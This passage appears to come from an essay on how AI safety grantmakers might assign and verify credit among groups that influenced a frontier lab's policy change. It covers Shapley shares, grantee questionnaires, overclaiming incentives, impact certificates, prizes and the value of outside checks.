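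The critic is right that shares don't measure causation, but an agreed share doesn't have to. The OECD can assign 50 per cent for arranging a loan without believing that the arranger is exactly half the cause of it, because the figure is a convention that makes the total come out right. The objection is much stronger against funders who use shares to choose grants. The critic would have them look for the worst bottleneck and the cheapest way to relieve it, which is close to asking what the next dollar would do. A grantmaker can accept that advice and still use shares when somebody needs a total.

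### A procedure for an AI safety grantmaker

The grantmaker can start by opening one record for each lab change and entering every grantee's claim in it, using the same columns as the table of claims about OpenAI. The grantmaker should itself describe the change and set its value, here 20 units a year, so that A and B can't value the rule differently. Ideally, it should open the record with the first grant, before the lab decides, and note when the lab seems likely to act anyway, because a dated prediction is hard to revise later to suit the result.

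Each grantee then names everyone else whose work mattered, including groups it dislikes, and the grantmaker compares the lists. If A lists B and C while B lists only itself, the grantmaker can ask them about the discrepancy. The OECD similarly has each lender report the total public investment in a project as well as its own, so that conflicting totals can be spotted. For technical advice, where causation is harder to see, the OECD also asks for the names of the other public funders and a justification of the causal claim.

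The grantee also estimates when the change would have happened without it, and gives a range. *Impact evaluation toolkit for giving multiplier organisations v0.1* (Whitfield, 2025), written for charities that raise money for other charities, recommends two figures for every uncertain input: the expected value and the value a reasonable sceptic would choose. The reasons for both should be in writing. In the earlier case where A thought someone else might have drafted the rule, A's expected impact was 62 units. A sceptic might suppose that another group would have written the rule two years later, which gives 40. The record should show both figures and the full range from zero to 100.

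Adding up everyone's most sceptical answers gives a lower bound, not a realistic estimate. When Whitfield combined all the sceptical assumptions about Giving What We Can, the estimated donations it caused fell from $6 to $0.90 for each dollar it spent. He thought it very unlikely that every assumption was wrong in the same direction.

Most records will never need shares. If one funder paid for both A and C, it lists the rule once, at 100 units, and names both grantees. Shares help when A's funder and C's funder each publish a total and somebody will add the totals together. In that case, the funders can agree on fixed shares by role before the lab decides, for example 40 per cent for people inside the lab, 40 for drafting and 20 for public pressure. Groups with the same role divide that role's share, so A gains nothing by splitting and the two campaigns get 10 units each. These figures are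 close to the Shapley values in the original example, but nobody has to recalculate them when a third campaign joins. They would not suit a change that needed no campaign, for which the funders would have to agree on different roles.

Large claims need an outside check. Giving What We Can surveyed nine people who had each given between $140,000 and $530,000 through its platform in 2024 without having taken a pledge. Five replied, and only one said that Giving What We Can had increased the amount, by about $4,000. That was 0.3 per cent of what the five had given, so the evaluation excluded all donors without a pledge who gave $140,000 or more. Five people are a small sample, but the largest donations in the records turned out to be the ones the charity had influenced least, and an evaluator who multiplied all donations by a typical rate would have missed this. An organization may likewise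 have had little influence on a famous decision at a frontier lab, because so many other people were also working on it.

The check could be two or three conversations with people who saw the decision being made. The checker should choose these people, since a grantee will suggest ones who agree with it.

An outside evaluator won't always produce a lower number than the organization itself. For its evaluation of 2020 to 2022, Giving What We Can multiplied the donations that pledgers had recorded by 127 per cent, because its surveys suggested that people gave more than they recorded. It then multiplied by 30 per cent, the share it believed it had caused. The research group CEARCH later used 78 per cent for the first step, because studies of self-reported giving had made it doubt the records, and 50 per cent for the second. Whitfield lists all four figures. They work out to 38 cents of donations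 caused per recorded dollar on the charity's figures and 39 cents on CEARCH's, though the two evaluations cover different years. Because the evaluators disagreed on both steps, a funder who compared only the final numbers would have thought the estimate much firmer than it was.

### What to ask a grantee

The questionnaire can fit on one page, below the grantmaker's description of the change. These are A's answers.

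| Question | A's answer |
| --- | --- |
| If your group had done nothing, when would the lab have made this change? Give a chance for each date. | Never, 50%. Two years later, 30%. At the same time, 20%. |
| Why do you think so? | We know of one other group that had begun a draft. |
| What would a well-informed sceptic say? | Two years later. |
| Would the change have been weaker without you? | If it had happened at all, it would have been much the same. |
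| What did you do, and when? Attach something with a date on it. | We sent the attached draft eight months before the decision. |
| Who else helped, inside or outside the lab? You need not name anyone at risk. | Someone inside the lab, and campaigns B and C. |
| What would your staff have done instead? | Written a report of little value. |
| What could end or weaken the change? | A new competitor without a similar rule. |
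| Who could confirm your account? | We will tell the checker by telephone. |
| Which other funders have you told about this result, and what did you say? | One. We said that we drafted the rule and that others pressed for it. |

The checker doesn't ask anyone for a percentage of the credit. The question about the date comes first because it matters most and because people are more likely to answer the first question than the rest. When Giving What We Can put the first question of each survey in the email, far more people answered that question. Lab employees don't have to fill in a foundation's form, so the checker might send them only the first question. Whitfield also warns that people tend to give the answer that seems expected, and recommends neutral wording. "When would the lab have made this change?" is better than "How important was A's work?"

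### What happens when credit brings money

A grantee who expects to be paid for credit has a reason to slant every answer on that page. Suppose a funder divides credit using Shapley values and pays $10,000 per unit. A should get 41.7 units, or about $417,000. If the outside groups leave the insider off the list, A's share rises to 66.7 units and each campaign's doubles from 8.3 to 16.7. All three groups gain at the expense of the insider, who may be unable to complain without losing their job.

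The record should therefore always have a line for people inside the lab, with its own share of the credit, even when nobody can fill in a name. Outside groups then gain nothing by leaving insiders out. The OECD keeps some development banks' confidential loan data in a separate encrypted database that only a few staff can open. A grantmaker could store names the same way, but it would be safer not to collect them, because so few people at a lab work on any one policy that even a job title may identify someone. The record can instead name a checker who spoke to a person with direct knowledge, though readers then have to trust the checker.

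How groups overclaim depends on the rules. If each group may report the whole result, A's claim of 100 units takes nothing from B, and neither has any reason to challenge the other. If they must divide the credit, they become rivals. Each will then look for errors in the other's account, which helps the grantmaker, but each may also belittle work that it knows was important. The grantmaker can reduce this belittling by collecting all the answers before sharing any of them.

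B has the hardest question to answer honestly. The lab would have adopted the rule on the same day without B, because of C. B is unlikely to report this if doing so would end its funding, so the grantmaker has to promise in advance to judge B's grant by its forecast value of 24 units, not by the result. B may still not believe the promise until it sees another group honestly report that it made no difference and keep its funding.

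Paying groups for credit can also make them avoid each other. The critic of charity rankings tells a story about two charities with almost the same goal. One asks the other for an introduction to some politicians. The second charity's founder knows that the introduction would probably help the cause, but fears that donors would move to the first charity and that the second would have to let somebody go. The founder deletes the email. Donors never learn about it and see only that one charity has done better than the other, so they may reward the one that held back.

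The questionnaire won't reveal a deleted email, but the grantmaker can ask each group who helped it most and note which names recur. A reader of the story suggested that charities write endorsements describing how others had worked with them, and show these to donors. Two friendly groups could easily trade endorsements, so an endorsement is stronger evidence when it comes from a group that competes for the same grants. Changing the payment formula may not solve the problem either, given Doron-Arad and Mossel's impossibility theorem.

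If the first group to announce a victory usually gets the credit, groups will rush to announce. Lab executives may then be less willing to make the next concession if a campaign presented the last one as their defeat, and a triumphant account of the change may expose an insider who helped. The grantmaker can set a closing date for claims, perhaps three months after the lab's decision, and treat all claims that arrive before it alike. It should also give no weight to press coverage that only repeats a group's announcement.

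### Prizes and impact certificates

Some funders would rather pay for results than for plans. They can award a prize after a lab changes its policy, or buy an impact certificate, a claim to the good done by a finished piece of work. The funder buys the certificate from the people who did the work and pays what the result seems to have been worth. An investor might also buy it early, paying for the work in the hope of selling the certificate to the funder later. Mowshowitz's case for rewarding past success supports both prizes and certificates.

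Contributors to a joint result must agree on shares before selling it, or two of them may sell the same thing. Suppose a buyer treats D's 30 units per $1m as the going rate. The rule is then worth $3.33m, and the four contributors agree to divide that in proportion to their Shapley values.

| | Share | Payment | Spending | Gain or loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insider | 41.7% | $1.39m | None | +$1.39m |
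| A | 41.7% | $1.39m | $2m | −$0.61m |
| B | 8.3% | $0.28m | $1m | −$0.72m |
| C | 8.3% | $0.28m | $0.5m | −$0.22m |

All three groups lose money on the rule, even though it was nearly as good value as D's work. If they had kept the whole price, they would have lost only $0.17m between them, but part of the price goes to the insider, who had no costs to recover. A buyer will want to be sure that no rival claim exists, so A could refuse to sign until it got its $2m back, and the insider could hold out as well.

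The insider may not be able to take the money in any case. An employee who accepts $1.39m from an outside funder for changing their employer's policy has a conflict of interest, and the lab would have good reason to distrust everything that person had argued for. That share is better left unsold. The three groups would then receive $1.94m for work that cost $3.5m, so the funder would have to pay above the going rate or cover their costs in advance with an ordinary grant.

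Payment after the fact also puts the risk of failure on the groups. To break even over time, a group with a 50 per cent chance of success has to receive twice its costs when it wins. A small nonprofit can't wait several years for that without an investor, who will want a return. Paying only for successes can also reward campaigns that risk doing harm. If a campaign is as likely to lose 100 units of value by antagonizing a lab as it is to gain 100, its expected value is zero, but it is still profitable for the group if the buyer charges nothing for failures.

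A lab can also withdraw a policy after somebody has paid for it. Anthropic dropped its 2023 pledge to pause after 29 months, and anyone who had paid for the pledge's full expected value at the start would have regretted it. The buyer could instead pay for each year that the policy stays in force. For the invented rule, that would be $0.67m a year for five years. If the lab dropped the rule after two years, the buyer would have paid $1.33m for 40 units, the same price per unit as before.

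Paul Christiano and Katja Grace ran an early trial in 2015, buying certificates for projects that people had already finished. A small trial like this can show whether people will sell and agree on a price, but not whether a nonprofit would act differently years earlier in the hope of a sale, or whether several rivals and an anonymous employee could agree on who owned the credit for a lab's decision.

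The critic of rankings argues more generally that certificates create incentives only as good as the buyer's judgment. A careless buyer will reward the same behaviour that a careless grantmaker would. Selling a certificate may also suggest that one necessary contributor owns a piece of the result, which raises the objection to shares again.

A prize is simpler because the funder can decide who gets what without the winners' agreement. For a lab policy, a modest prize on top of ordinary grants seems more workable than a market in certificates. The grants would pay for the work, and the prize would show that funders had noticed it.

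### When judgment is enough

All of this takes time that people could spend on the work itself. The evaluation of Giving What We Can took its research team four months, even though its results were mostly sums of money, which are much easier to count than influence over a lab. An experienced grantmaker might instead talk to people, form a view of which groups are effective, and fund those.

There is a good case for doing that. There are only a handful of frontier labs, so one person can know most of the people involved. Someone inside a lab may say things in private that a questionnaire would not bring out. Grantees also can't exploit a formula if the grantmaker doesn't use one. And the procedure depends on judgment at every step anyway, since somebody has to decide what the rule was worth and whether to believe A about the other draft.

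Grantmakers hear much more from the groups that want their money than from anybody else, and a good storyteller will tend to seem effective. Two people at the same foundation may each renew a grant because of the same victory without realizing that the other has done so. If neither wrote down a prediction, neither can check whether their judgment was good.

An outside check is worth paying for only if it could change a decision. In the invented example, suppose a funder has $1m to give to A or D and assumes that A's next project will go as well as its last. A's record implies 50, 20 or zero units per $1m, with chances of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The average is 31, just above D's 30, so without a check the funder would choose A. A perfect check would show which figure was right, and the funder would then give to A if it was 50 and to D otherwise, for an average of 40 units. Buying the extra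 9 units from D would cost $300,000, so the funder should be willing to pay up to that amount for the check.

Real checks make mistakes. If this one were right only three times in four about whether A had been indispensable, the expected gain would fall to 4.25 units, worth about $140,000. A check of that quality costing $20,000 would pay for itself on grants above roughly $140,000. It would be worth less if A were about to approach a very different lab, because A's record would be a weaker guide to the next grant. If every plausible estimate put A above 30, the check would be worth nothing, however large the grant.

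The shared record easily passes this test because it takes only an hour or two and can stop a foundation from paying twice for the same victory. The questionnaire makes sense when a grantee asks for a renewal based on a win it claims. When a grant is too small to justify a check, or the answer wouldn't change the grant, the funder might as well rely on judgment and write down the reasons.
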